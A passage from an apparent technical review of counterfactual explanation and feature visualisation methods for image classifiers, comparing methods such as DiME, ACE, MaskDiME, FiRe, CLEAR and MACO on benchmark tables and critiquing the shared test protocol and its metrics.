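| Plug & Play networks | Gradients | None | AlexNet, a captioning network |
| MACO | Gradients | None, as it has no generator | FlexiViT, ViT, ResNetV2 |
| DiME | Gradients | None | DenseNet, ResNet-18, linear classifier on CLIP |
| ACE | Gradients | None | DenseNet, ResNet-18, linear classifier on CLIP |
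| DiG-IN | Gradients | None | ResNet50, SE-ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT, CLIP |
| TIME | Outputs, plus its training images | Some, on those images | DenseNet |
| Global Counterfactual Directions | Outputs | A small proxy network | DenseNet |
| LeapFactual | Decisions | A flow model conditioned on its classes | Neural networks, human annotators |
| FeatInv | Internal features | An add-on to a diffusion model | ResNet50, ConvNeXt, SwinV2 |
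| Network inversion | Gradients | A whole generator | Convolutional networks |

All ten methods explain networks that take images, and none needs a robust or noise-trained classifier. The last column shows which classifiers researchers have tried, but the methods should work on more. For example, Global Counterfactual Directions uses only the classifier's scores, so it should not be limited to DenseNets, a family of convolutional networks, though its main experiments use only those.

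### The cost of working without gradients

Backpropagation computes the whole gradient of a class score in one pass. A black-box method sees only the classifier's outputs, so it would have to estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time, which takes 196,609 runs of the classifier for a 256 by 256 colour image. Black-box methods therefore tend to search a much shorter code, such as the 512 numbers in Global Counterfactual Directions.

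Sobieski and Biecek compared black-box methods with gradient-based ones on faces. Each cell gives the flip rate in percent, then COUT, which is higher when the most heavily edited pixels are enough to change the decision. The ACE figures are for the version that penalises the sum of absolute pixel changes.

| Method | Access | CelebA-HQ, age | CelebA-HQ, smile | CelebA, age | CelebA, smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
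| DiME | Gradients | 97.0 / 0.56 | 97.0 / 0.65 | 99.0 / 0.44 | 97.2 / 0.53 |
| ACE | Gradients | 95.0 / 0.40 | 95.0 / 0.55 | 96.2 / 0.72 | 97.6 / 0.78 |
| TIME | Outputs | 89.9 / 0.31 | 97.1 / 0.63 | 84.3 / 0.33 | 89.9 / 0.32 |
| Global Counterfactual Directions | Outputs | 96.0 / 0.30 | 97.5 / 0.51 | 96.0 / 0.32 | 97.2 / 0.40 |

Global Counterfactual Directions doesn't use gradients, yet its flip rate is almost as high as that of methods that do. But its COUT is lower than DiME's and ACE's on all four tasks, so its edits probably also change things the classifier ignores. Sobieski and Biecek warn that black-box methods are prone to this because they get a much weaker signal from the classifier.

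Their remedy is a heat map showing which edits affected the classifier's score. They move from the photograph to the counterfactual in small steps and divide each change in the score by the change in each pixel. For one smile edit, the map highlighted the teeth and the tip of the nose but barely marked changes to the eyes and a hair clip.

If a pixel changes by the same amount at every step, the formula assigns it the entire change in the score, whether it belongs to a tooth or to the hair clip. The map can therefore separate relevant from irrelevant pixels only when they change at uneven rates along the path.

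The method also worked on chest X-rays, where one direction per finding flipped the classifier's decision on 75% (for lung lesions) to 91% (for lung opacity) of the images.

DiDAE avoids gradients differently. Bender and Morik replace the classifier with a linear one that imitates it on the embeddings $z$ of a foundation model such as CLIP. If the linear classifier scores an image by $w^\top z$, then moving along a concept direction $v$ to

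$$z' = z - \frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v}\,v$$

reverses the sign of the score exactly, with no search. A diffusion decoder then turns $z'$ into an image. On faces this produced about 12 images per second, compared with about 0.01 for DiME and ACE. The formula guarantees a flip only for the imitation, though, and only before decoding. When the classifier under test was a ResNet-18 that detects blond hair, 42% of the images flipped both it and a distilled copy.

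### One generator for every classifier

Plug & Play networks are so named because the generator stays fixed while the classifier changes. Nguyen and colleagues trained the generator on ImageNet and then attached an AlexNet that recognises scenes. The generator produced realistic images of alleys and hotel rooms, although its training data had no such classes. Attaching a captioning network worked less well. The method failed on "people" and "giraffe", which are not among the generator's training categories, and some images with high-scoring captions were unrecognisable. So although any classifier can be attached, the fixed generator limits which ones the method can explain.

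The earlier deep generator network had a similar problem with architectures unlike CaffeNet, the AlexNet variant whose features its generator had learned to invert. Its images were worse for GoogLeNet and worst for ResNet-50. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the mismatch with CaffeNet and the difficulty of passing gradients through deeper networks are possible causes. They wanted a prior that works equally well for all architectures so that people could compare networks.

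DiG-IN comes closer to this. Stable Diffusion has seen a far wider range of pictures than an ImageNet generator, and its features don't come from any of the ImageNet classifiers that Augustin and colleagues explain. (Its text encoder is from the CLIP family, so it is less independent of a CLIP classifier.)

FeatInv and network inversion instead require new training for each classifier. For FeatInv, this takes 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors. Separate training also makes classifiers harder to compare, because differences between their images may come from the classifiers themselves or from one generator having trained better than the other.

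### Robust helpers and noise-trained twins

Some methods outside the table need a special classifier. DVCE uses a robust classifier as a helper, which can add content of its own. DiG-IN works without one. In a user study by Augustin and colleagues, participants rated 76% of DiG-IN's counterfactuals as realistic, compared with 40% of DVCE's. This doesn't show that the helper made DVCE's images less realistic, because DiG-IN also has a much stronger generator.

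DAM, which Tan (2024) built for 3D point clouds, needs a noise-trained twin. A point cloud is an unordered list of points on an object's surface, and networks that classify such lists have no grid of pixels to work with. DAM synthesises a shape for a class with a diffusion model, and the classifier under test, $F$, has never seen half-noised shapes. Tan therefore continues training a copy, $F'$, on noisy data and mixes the two gradients:

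$$g_t = W_t\,\nabla \log F(x_t) + (1 - W_t)\,\nabla \log F'(x_t, t)$$

The weight $W_t$ is near zero when the shape is mostly noise and reaches one at the end, so the rough outline of a chair or an aeroplane comes largely from the gradient of the noise-trained network rather than the classifier being explained. The two networks start from the same weights, but training on noise can change which features a network uses.

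### Changing the architecture

A method can run on an architecture and still work badly. In Väth and colleagues' experiment, the same software produced flip rates from 45% to 99% across six trained classifiers. Bender and Morik found a similar effect on the blond-hair task. The table gives the share of images that flipped both the classifier and its distilled copy.

| Method | ResNet-18 | Linear classifier on CLIP |
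|---|---|---|
| DiME | 20.0% | 10.5% |
| ACE | 26.5% | 11.5% |
| FastDiME | 12.0% | 11.5% |
| SCE | 92.0% | Cannot run |
| DiDAE | 42.0% | 49.0% |

SCE is far ahead on ResNet-18, but it has to retrain the classifier from random weights. Bender and Morik say this is impossible for a linear classifier on a frozen foundation model. DiDAE suits such classifiers particularly well because they are already linear. The best method therefore depends on the classifier, which an average over both columns would hide.

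### MACO and its automatic comparison

Feature visualisation without a learned generator worked on older networks such as VGG but failed on newer ones. Fel and colleagues attribute this failure to fine, high-frequency patterns. When they used an older method to optimise images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, the images had far more high-frequency energy than real photographs.

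MACO prevents this with the Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$, which represents an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude $r$ (its strength) and a phase $\varphi$ (its position). MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over real photographs and searches only over the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Bigl[f_c\bigl(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lvert\mathcal{F}(x)\rvert$$

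Here $\tau$ takes a random crop and adds noise, so the image has to activate the class from many different crops. Fixing the magnitudes is based on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. It halves the number of values to optimise and removes the need to tune a penalty weight. The fixed magnitudes are still a prior, but a weak one, because they are the same for every class and every classifier.

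Fel and colleagues compared MACO with two older methods. One optimises all the Fourier values, as Olah and co-authors did in 2017, and the other optimises pixels. Both used ten kinds of random transformation, while MACO used two. The classifiers were ResNetV2, which is convolutional, and two transformers, ViT and FlexiViT. For each one they scored 500 images, each made for one ImageNet class, in three ways:

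- *Plausibility* is the distance from an image to real photographs of its class, measured in a network's intermediate features. Lower is better.
- *FID* compares the images with ImageNet's validation photographs.
- *Transferability* is the share of images that another classifier assigns to the intended class.

Each cell of the next table gives plausibility and then FID.

| Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
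|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1473 / 230.7 | 1097 / 241.7 | 1248 / 312.7 |
| Fourier | 1815 / 250.3 | 1817 / 257.8 | 1837 / 318.2 |
| Pixels | 1866 / 247.1 | 1920 / 268.6 | 1933 / 346.4 |

MACO has the best score in every column. Its plausibility distance is 19% to 40% lower than the Fourier method's. The FID differences are less convincing, especially the gap of 5.5 on ResNetV2, because FID is unreliable with only 500 images. All the FID values are also very high, so none of these images would pass for a photograph.

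The methods differ more clearly in transferability. Fel and colleagues report it for MACO and the Fourier method, tested on six other classifiers. Each cell gives MACO's percentage first, then the Fourier method's.

| Judge | Images for FlexiViT | Images for ViT | Images for ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68 / 38 | 48 / 37 | 93 / 36 |
| VGG16 | 64 / 30 | 50 / 30 | 90 / 20 |
| Xception | 85 / 61 | 73 / 62 | 97 / 64 |
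| EfficientNet | 88 / 25 | 63 / 25 | 82 / 21 |
| ConvNeXt (tiny) | 96 / 52 | 84 / 55 | 93 / 60 |
| DenseNet | 84 / 32 | 66 / 31 | 93 / 25 |
| Average | 81 / 40 | 64 / 40 | 91 / 38 |

MACO wins all 18 comparisons. ConvNeXt, for example, recognises 96% of its images for FlexiViT and 52% of the Fourier method's.

The averages also show that MACO's success depends on the classifier. Its ResNetV2 images transfer best, even though their FID is the worst of MACO's. All six judges are convolutional networks, like ResNetV2, so part of their agreement may come from tendencies that convolutional networks share. A few transformers among the judges would have tested this.

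### Why the comparison leaves out learned priors

Fel and colleagues excluded every method with a learned image prior. They argue that such a prior makes images look natural, so it would inevitably improve FID and plausibility scores, whether or not the images explained the classifier better. They also object that nobody can separate the classifier's contribution from the prior's.

The argument is even stronger for transferability. MACO's fixed magnitudes contain no information about what a white shark looks like, so if ConvNeXt recognises a shark in a MACO image, the shark must have come from the classifier under test, whereas Stable Diffusion can draw a shark from the word alone. The exclusion is therefore reasonable, but we can't tell from the results whether MACO explains a classifier better or worse than DiG-IN.

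Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores may penalize useful images. An image may have to depart from the spectrum of natural photographs to expose a spurious feature, and it would then score worse.

### FeatInv and recent feature inversion

FeatInv, by Neukirch and colleagues, examines what a classifier retains of a particular photograph, whereas class synthesis shows what activates one class. FeatInv takes the last feature map before the classifier averages over positions. For ResNet50, this is a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell. A trainable add-on called a ControlNet feeds the map into a frozen diffusion model, which generates a photograph that should produce similar features. The text prompt specifies only a high-quality image, so it doesn't reveal the class.

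They reconstructed 10,000 validation photographs for each of three classifiers, then ran all three classifiers on every set of reconstructions. The table gives the percentage of reconstructions for which the top prediction for the original photograph, made by the classifier being run, was still among its top five, followed by the percentage for which it was still first.

| Judge | Images from ResNet50 features | Images from ConvNeXt features | Images from SwinV2 features |
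|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 87 / 63 | 92 / 72 | 94 / 77 |
| ConvNeXt | 85 / 60 | 94 / 76 | 95 / 79 |
| SwinV2 | 87 / 65 | 95 / 80 | 95 / 81 |

Neukirch and colleagues interpret the high off-diagonal values as evidence of robustness. In the first row, however, ResNet50 keeps its original prediction for 63% of the images made from its own features and for 77% of those made from SwinV2's. If the table measured how well an image shows what ResNet50 responds to, ResNet50's own images should score highest in that row.

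A simpler interpretation is that it measures how much of each photograph the reconstruction recovers. The ConvNeXt and SwinV2 reconstructions resemble the originals down to colours and fine detail, while ResNet50's often match only the content and layout. A method that returned the original photograph would score 100% in all nine cells.

The position of the features matters. In a control where Neukirch and colleagues first averaged the features over the whole image, the classifiers kept their own top prediction for only 18% to 23% of the reconstructions.

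*Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, November 2026) aims to recover the original image from a network's features. It considers a camera that runs the first part of the network and sends only the features to a server. The method needs about 68,000 pairs of images and features, but not the network's weights or gradients. A separate network predicts the average image consistent with the features and how uncertain each part of that image is. A flow model, also conditioned on the features, then turns a random draw from that prediction into a sharp image.

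The method was tested on ConvNeXt, Swin and three general-purpose vision transformers (DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and PE), a wider range than FeatInv's. On ConvNeXt features, the LPIPS distance between the recovered image and the original photograph was 0.171, compared with 0.346 for FeatInv retrained in the same setting. CLIP gave the recovered image the same label as the original in 80.6% of cases, compared with 72.4% for FeatInv. The method assumes that the features keep the layout of the image, which rules out some networks.

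For an explanation, it matters more whether the image reproduces the features of the network being inverted, and the images that other models recognize best do not always do this most closely. On Swin, the new method had the best LPIPS and the best CLIP agreement (81.4%, against 80.4% for the rival method FIA-Flow), but FIA-Flow came closer to Swin's own features, with a distance of 0.566 against 0.591.

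### When every classifier recognises the image

Transferability is ambiguous because an image that no other classifier recognises may be an adversarial example, while one that they all recognise may show what the class looks like and nothing about the classifier under test.

A method that ignored the classifier and returned Stable Diffusion's picture for "a photograph of a white shark" would have excellent transferability and would appear to work on every architecture. Augustin and colleagues report that a standard and a robust transformer both classified most such pictures correctly, with high confidence, before any optimisation.

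DAM's results raise this suspicion because its diffusion model receives the class label as an input, so it could generate a recognisable aeroplane without the classifier. Tan concludes that DAM's performance doesn't depend on the classifier's architecture, and its scores for PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and PointMLP are close, with FIDs between 0.008 and 0.010 on a point-cloud version of the measure. But we would expect near-identical scores even if the classifier had no effect.

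There are also good explanations with poor transferability, such as DiG-IN's images on which two classifiers disagree. The search for them maximises

$$p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x)$$

for classifiers $f$ and $g$. With a robust transformer as $f$ and a standard one as $g$, the objects kept their shape but became smooth and cartoon-like. The robust classifier's confidence rose, while the standard classifier gave the images a confidence of zero. Earlier research had already found that robust classifiers rely more on shape, so the images show something true about $f$, yet their transferability to $g$ is nil.

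With CLIP as $f$ and a ConvNeXt as $g$, the search produced images of waffles that CLIP labels "waffle iron" and an image of a bar in outer space that it labels "space bar". Augustin and colleagues then found similar real images online, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. A benchmark that rewarded transferability would have scored these findings lower.

### Swapping the classifier

One can test directly whether a method gives the same picture for every classifier. Keep the generator, the random seed, the starting prompt and the target class fixed, and change only the classifier:

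1. Generate an image for each classifier, and stop every run at the same confidence, since gradients differ in size between networks.
2. Generate one more image with the classifier switched off, to see what the generator draws by itself.
3. Repeat the first step with two copies of one architecture trained from different starting weights.
4. Measure the distances between all these images, then show each image to every classifier.

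DiG-IN would suit this test because its sampler is deterministic. With the same starting noise and prompt, any difference between two images must come from the classifiers.

The last step gives a table like FeatInv's. Let $T_{ij}$ be the share of images made for classifier $i$ that classifier $j$ assigns to the intended class. With $K$ classifiers, the advantage of an image's own classifier is

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} T_{ii} - \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} T_{ij}$$

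For FeatInv's top predictions, this gives 73.3% for a classifier evaluating images made from its own features and 72.2% for the other classifiers, so $S$ is about one percentage point. Almost nothing in those predictions is specific to the classifier that supplied the features. $S$ cannot be calculated for MACO's results because none of the three classifiers it explained was also used to evaluate the images.

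A large $S$ isn't always good, since an adversarial example that fools only one network would get the maximum. The two retrained copies help to interpret a large $S$. If their images differ as much as those for two different architectures, the differences probably come from chance variation in the weights. If the copies' images are similar but the architectures' images aren't, the images may show a real difference between the architectures, which one can check on real photographs, as Augustin and colleagues did.

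Identical images for two classifiers are also hard to interpret on their own, because classifiers trained on the same photographs may well use the same features. The test should also include a pair known to differ, such as a robust and a standard transformer. If a method produces the same image for both, it runs on both classifiers but fails to show a known difference.

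## The shared test protocol and its current results

Counterfactual methods have a nearly standard test. In 2023 Jeanneret and colleagues assembled datasets, trained classifiers and scores for the ACE paper, and papers from 2026 still use them. This common set-up removes some of the differences that make scores from separate papers hard to compare, but several remain.

### Datasets and classifiers

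| Dataset | Image size | Classes to switch between | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 128 × 128 | smiling or not, young or old | DenseNet-121 |
| CelebA-HQ | 256 × 256 | smiling or not, young or old | DenseNet-121 |
| BDD100K and BDD-OIA | 512 × 256 | "forward" or "slow down" | DenseNet-121 |
| ImageNet | 256 × 256 | sorrel and zebra, cougar and cheetah, Persian and Egyptian cat | ResNet-50 |

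BDD100K contains street scenes for autonomous driving, and BDD-OIA extends it with more labels for driving decisions. Each dataset has one fixed classifier. Jeanneret and colleagues reused the trained face and driving classifiers from the papers on DiME and STEEX, two early counterfactual methods. Later papers use the same weights, so no method is tested on an easier classifier than the others.

The ImageNet part of the protocol is the least settled. Jeanneret and colleagues wrote that the field still needed a suitable test for such complex data. They argued that because the classifier also uses the background, it is unsound to pick a target class without knowing what the classifier relies on. Some of their own edits from zebra to sorrel made the background look like a stable.

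The scores include flip rate, COUT, FID, split FID and the LPIPS diversity test from the DiME paper. The protocol also has five measures of closeness, or how little a counterfactual differs from the original photograph.

### Five measures of closeness

Two of the measures apply only to faces and use a face-recognition network. *Face verification accuracy* (FVA) is the share of pairs in which the network judges the original and the edited portrait to show the same person. *Face similarity* (FS) drops the yes-or-no judgement and averages the cosine between the network's descriptions $e$ of the two images:

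$$\mathrm{FS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\bigl(e(x_i),\ e(x'_i)\bigr)$$

Jeanneret and colleagues introduced FS because FVA barely distinguishes between good methods. On CelebA smiles, DiME scores 98.3% on FVA and 0.73 on FS, while ACE scores 99.9% and 0.87. Most of the top methods in the CelebA-HQ tables now have an FVA of exactly 100%.

*SimSiam similarity* ($S^3$) is the same cosine similarity computed with features from SimSiam, a network trained without labels, so it also works for streets and animals. To validate it, Jeanneret and colleagues scored four sets of CelebA-HQ pairs with both FS and $S^3$: random pairs, DiME's edits, ACE's finished edits and ACE's unrefined edits. Both measures ranked the sets in the same order, with ACE's unrefined edits first, even though these can contain visible artefacts. For smiles, their FS was 0.92, compared with 0.89 for the finished edits. An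 adversarial example would also score highly, because it leaves the face recognisable.

The other two measures use a separate network that predicts CelebA's attributes, such as "eyeglasses" and "high cheekbones". The *mean number of attributes changed* (MNAC) counts the attributes that differ between the original and the edit. The *correlation difference* (CD) compares how attributes change together in the edits with how they correlate in the dataset, and sums the differences. Lower values are better for both.

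MNAC and CD can conflict. People's cheeks usually rise when they smile, so an edit that changes only the mouth scores well on MNAC and badly on CD, while an edit that changes the whole expression does the reverse. It isn't obvious which edit explains a smile classifier better. If the classifier uses only the mouth, the change in the cheeks is unnecessary, however natural it looks.

Authors also describe CD in different ways. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) calls it "counterfactual difference". *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* describes it as the average number of non-target attributes that change by accident, which is closer to a definition of MNAC.

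### Results on CelebA-HQ faces

Three methods from 2026, all from one group at the Technical University of Denmark, hold most of the top places. MaskDiME speeds up DiME by estimating the clean image in one step. At each diffusion step, it also confines the edit to the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest, about 5% of the image for smiles. FiRe followed in August and CLEAR in October.

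The table shows results for the smile task. RCSB is the method from the region-constraint paper, ECED is the one that builds counterfactuals from visual explanations, and LDCE is the text-conditioned version of latent diffusion counterfactuals. The ACE row is for the version that penalises the sum of absolute pixel changes.

| Method | FID | Split FID | FS | MNAC | CD | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
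| FiRe | 1.98 | 17.9 | 0.93 | 1.22 | 2.58 | 0.62 | 99.9% |
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 17.4 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 2.28 | 0.65 | 99.6% |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 18.1 | 0.94 | 1.41 | 2.67 | 0.69 | 99.4% |
| RCSB | 3.04 | 20.0 | 0.94 | 1.22 | 3.22 | 0.83 | 98.9% |
| ACE | 3.21 | 20.2 | 0.89 | 1.56 | 2.61 | 0.55 | 95.0% |
| ECED | 7.56 | 24.9 | 0.90 | 1.32 | 5.08 | 0.84 | not given |
| TIME | 10.98 | 23.8 | 0.79 | 2.97 | 2.32 | 0.63 | 97.1% |
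| LDCE | 13.6 | 25.8 | 0.76 | 2.44 | 1.68 | 0.34 | not given |
| DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.82 | 0.65 | 97.0% |

All rows except FiRe's come from the table Zeng and colleagues published for CLEAR. That table marks CLEAR's FID as the best on both face tasks but omits FiRe, which most of the same people had published two months earlier. FiRe has a lower FID than CLEAR on smiles (1.98 against 2.18) and age (3.02 against 4.11). CLEAR has the better split FID on smiles, while FiRe has the better one on age (18.6 against 19.0).

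No method leads on every metric. ECED and RCSB have the highest COUT, and LDCE and DiME have the lowest CD. DiME's low CD fits the conflict between CD and MNAC, since DiME edits the whole image and changes more than twice as many attributes as RCSB. Guo and colleagues likewise suggest that MaskDiME has a higher CD than DiME because MaskDiME edits only a small area.

The differences in FID among the top methods are small compared with the effect of a method's own settings. When Zeng and colleagues varied five of CLEAR's settings one at a time on this task, its FID ranged from 2.12 to 5.82. The lowest value came from shrinking the editable area from 5% to 3% of the pixels, which also cut the flip rate to 88.0%. The highest came from raising the guidance scale from 8 to 12.

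### Why the leaders have such low FIDs

FiRe's low FID and split FID come partly from a rule that stops editing as soon as the classifier gives the target class a probability of 85%. When Zeng and colleagues disabled this rule, FiRe's FID rose from 1.98 to 3.47, worse than ACE's 3.21, and its split FID rose from 17.9 to 22.9. The flip rate stayed at 99.9%.

CLEAR finishes by pasting the original pixels back outside the editable area. Without this step, its FID rises from 2.18 to 3.52, which is also worse than ACE's.

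So part of the progress since ACE consists of editing less of each image and copying more of it. This keeps the result closer to the original, which may be desirable in an explanation. But the tables present FID as a measure of realism, and these two experiments give little evidence of whether the edited mouths look more real than they did in 2023. Split FID doesn't resolve this either, because an untouched photograph gets about the best score on it. Guo and colleagues list the bias from large unmodified regions among their paper's limitations.

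A high COUT needs similar caution. On CelebA smiles, removing MaskDiME's masks raised its COUT from 0.87 to 0.96, but also raised its FID from 0.71 to 15.94 and left visible artefacts in the images. An unmasked early version of FiRe had a COUT of 0.88 and an FID of 19.13 on CelebA-HQ smiles. Optimising harder to change the classifier's output raises COUT, so RCSB's and ECED's lead on this metric doesn't by itself mean that their images are better explanations.

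### Driving scenes

On driving scenes ACE still has the lowest FID among the methods that Guo and colleagues compare.

| Method, on BDD100K | FID | Split FID | $S^3$ | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.02 | 6.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 99.9% |
| MaskDiME | 3.19 | 7.85 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 100.0% |
| DiME | 7.94 | 11.40 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 90.5% |
| TIME | 51.5 | 76.18 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 81.8% |

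ACE's edits here are so small that Jeanneret and colleagues enlarge them for the reader. They observe that ACE changes the decision by adding the colours of traffic lights to buildings. This could show that the classifier reacts to a red or green patch wherever it appears, which would be a valuable finding, or the edit could be close to an adversarial example. All the scores in the table would be excellent in either case. One could test this by painting such a patch on buildings in new photographs and checking whether the decision changes.

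Neither FiRe nor CLEAR has published results on driving scenes.

### ImageNet pairs

Each cell gives FID and then flip rate, as reported in the CLEAR paper. The ACE results are for the version that penalises squared pixel changes, which did better here on flip rate. The ECED results are for the better of its two versions, and the LDCE results are for the version guided by class labels.

| Method | Sorrel and zebra | Persian and Egyptian cat | Cougar and cheetah |
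|---|---|---|---|
| RCSB | 8.0 / 94.7% | 23.0 / 100% | 17.2 / 100% |
| CLEAR | 24.3 / 99.9% | 26.7 / 100% | 21.6 / 100% |
| ECED | 33.0 / 98.0% | 27.4 / 100% | 23.3 / 99.5% |
| MaskDiME | 32.5 / 99.7% | 36.2 / 100% | 37.4 / 100% |
| DVCE | 33.1 / 57.8% | 46.6 / 98.5% | 46.9 / 99.0% |
| ACE | 67.7 / 81.0% | 107.3 / 97.0% | 74.1 / 95.0% |
| LDCE | 84.2 / 88.0% | 102.7 / 99.0% | 71.0 / 100% |
| FastDiME | 96.5 / 14.0% | 193.6 / 20.0% | 133.0 / 18.0% |
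| DiME | 222.9 / 0.0% | 322.8 / 0.0% | 268.2 / 0.0% |

RCSB has the lowest FID on all three pairs, by a wide margin on the sorrel and zebra pair, and CLEAR comes second. CLEAR does better than RCSB on closeness, with $S^3$ scores of 0.96, 0.98 and 0.96, compared with 0.88, 0.87 and 0.92 for RCSB.

Unsuitable settings probably explain DiME's flip rates of zero, which come from the RCSB paper, where DiME was a rival method. DiME's default settings also failed on CelebA-HQ, where its flip rate was 41% until Jeanneret and colleagues strengthened its guidance and got 97%. Closely related methods also flip most images. The DiME-like variant that Väth and colleagues ran without a robust helper flipped ConvNeXt's prediction on 83% of ImageNet photographs, and MaskDiME, an extension of DiME with the same pretrained diffusion weights, flips nearly everything.

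The test sets may also differ in size. ACE's ImageNet flip rates are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 photographs per pair. A single pass over 100 photographs can't produce MaskDiME's 99.7% or CLEAR's 99.9%. Those figures may be averages over several passes, but if the newer papers used more photographs, that alone would lower their FIDs. Every ImageNet flip rate in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* is a multiple of one thirtieth, so its test sets may have been even smaller.

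### Running times

| Paper | Test | Speed reported |
|---|---|---|
| MaskDiME | 1,000 CelebA faces on an Nvidia V100 | over 30 times DiME's, 2.5 times FastDiME's |
| FiRe | 1,000 CelebA faces | 3 times MaskDiME's |
| CLEAR | 1,000 CelebA-HQ faces on an AMD MI250X | 2.5 times MaskDiME's, 58.1 times DiME's |

The papers consistently report that the newer methods are much faster, but nobody has timed FiRe against CLEAR. Their speedups over MaskDiME are similar but were measured at different image sizes.

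FiRe takes 6.37 minutes to explain its 1,000 faces, or about 0.4 seconds each, excluding training. It needs its own generator for each dataset, and training one for CelebA took 20.4 hours on four graphics processors, whereas MaskDiME and CLEAR use existing generators. FiRe saves roughly 13 minutes per 1,000 faces compared with MaskDiME, so it would have to explain about 96,000 faces before its total time was lower. For someone who wants a few hundred explanations of a classifier on new data, training time probably matters more than explanation speed.

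Memory use can matter as much as running time. Guo and colleagues report that MaskDiME needs about a tenth as much graphics memory as ACE and RCSB.

### Figures copied from earlier papers

Guo and colleagues say they took the baseline results in their tables from earlier papers. The older rows in the FiRe and CLEAR tables match theirs almost digit for digit, so they were presumably copied too. This copying has introduced errors that a reader of the newest table can't see, although it saves a lot of computation and should be harmless when the classifier and data are fixed.

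For example, all three Danish papers list ACE's flip rate on CelebA-HQ as 95.0% for both versions of ACE and for both smile and age. The ACE paper gives no flip rates in its CelebA-HQ table and reports in the text only that all versions succeed at least 95% of the time. The 95.0% figures seem to be this lower bound, reported as a measurement.

Another row appears to combine results from different runs. For the squared-distance version of ACE on CelebA age, the MaskDiME and FiRe tables give an FID of 2.08 and a flip rate of 77.5%. The ACE paper reports the same FID with a flip rate of 99.35%. The 77.5% must come from somewhere else, perhaps a later attempt to reproduce ACE.

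Rerunning the baselines can reverse their ranking on COUT, as it does on split FID. In the copied figures for CelebA-HQ smiles, DiME has a higher COUT than ACE (0.65 against 0.55). When *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* reran both, DiME scored −0.28 and ACE 0.24. The paper used the same pretrained generators and classifier weights, so the difference must come from the settings or the code that computes the score.

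FiRe's medical experiment avoids this problem. Zeng and colleagues reran every baseline on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, with the same classifier and data split. The task was to remove a pacemaker, which a classifier can use as a shortcut in place of signs of disease. FiRe had the best FID at 17.4, compared with 22.0 for MaskDiME, 29.2 for FastDiME and 51.7 for DiME. All four methods flipped the classifier's prediction for at least 97.7% of the images. The comparison is not independent, because Zeng and colleagues developed FiRe and also chose the baselines' settings.

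### What the protocol doesn't test

| | MaskDiME | FiRe | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest flip rate of its own | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Diversity score | in the text only | none | none |
| Classifier architectures | DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 |
| Faces | CelebA, CelebA-HQ | CelebA, CelebA-HQ | CelebA-HQ |
| Driving scenes | yes | no | no |
| ImageNet pairs | yes | no | yes |
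| Chest X-rays | no | yes | no |

Flip rates no longer separate the leading methods, since the difference between 99.4% and 99.9% is five images in a thousand. The protocol has no second classifier or distilled copy to check whether a flip is specific to one network, so the tables can't show whether some of these near-perfect rates come from adversarial edits.

The main tables no longer include diversity. Guo and colleagues give LPIPS scores in their text, from five runs per face on CelebA: 0.214 for DiME, 0.040 for MaskDiME and 0.017 for ACE. ACE's score is far below the 0.110 reported in its own paper, presumably because this test included ACE's final restoration step. Repeated runs have become more alike as edits have become smaller.

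Guo and colleagues consider MaskDiME's low score a sign of greater faithfulness, and they repeat the ACE paper's objection that DiME varies irrelevant background. They didn't test whether the remaining variation shows different reasons for the classifier's decisions.

The protocol tests generality even less. Each dataset comes with a single architecture, and both architectures are convolutional, so no transformers are tested. Fixing the classifiers makes comparisons fairer, but a method tuned to these few networks could rank differently on others, as DiDAE and SCE did when Bender and Morik changed the classifier.

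Researchers tune their methods' settings separately for each task, often by eye. Jeanneret and colleagues chose ACE's distance penalty by visual inspection, and Guo and colleagues chose MaskDiME's guidance strength the same way. A benchmark with one set of images for tuning and a hidden set for final scores would measure how well a method works on images it wasn't tuned on.

### A CelebA paper outside the protocol

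Not every new paper follows the ACE protocol, even when it tests on the same faces. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, C-VCE, with only one other, a latent-space version of DVCE. C-VCE's diffusion model contains a layer of named concepts, so a user can switch on "smiling" and the model redraws the face.

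They measure closeness with pixel distances and a face-recognition score, and also count how often a face detector fails on the result (2.4% of images for C-VCE, 3.8% for the baseline). They use "sFID" for a score that compares local windows of the images, a third meaning of the term. None of their figures can therefore be compared directly with those for CLEAR or FiRe.

One experiment by Oueslati and colleagues shows what kind of result a score like CD favours. They used both methods to try to add beards to women's faces, a combination that is very rare in CelebA. The baseline flipped 74.8% of the images and C-VCE flipped 1.3%. They count C-VCE's low rate as a success because the method preserves the correlations in the data. But it is a failure for someone auditing a beard classifier, who would want to know what the classifier does with a bearded woman, because C-VCE hardly ever produces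 such an image.

### Robustness on handwritten digits

A small benchmark from 2025 measures a property that the ACE protocol omits, whether an explanation survives small changes to the input or the classifier. Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu, in *Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models*, compared three methods on MNIST digits:

- REVISE searches the latent space of an autoencoder separately for each image.
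- CounteRGAN trains a GAN to output the difference to add to the image.
- C3LT trains a network that moves latent codes from one class to another.

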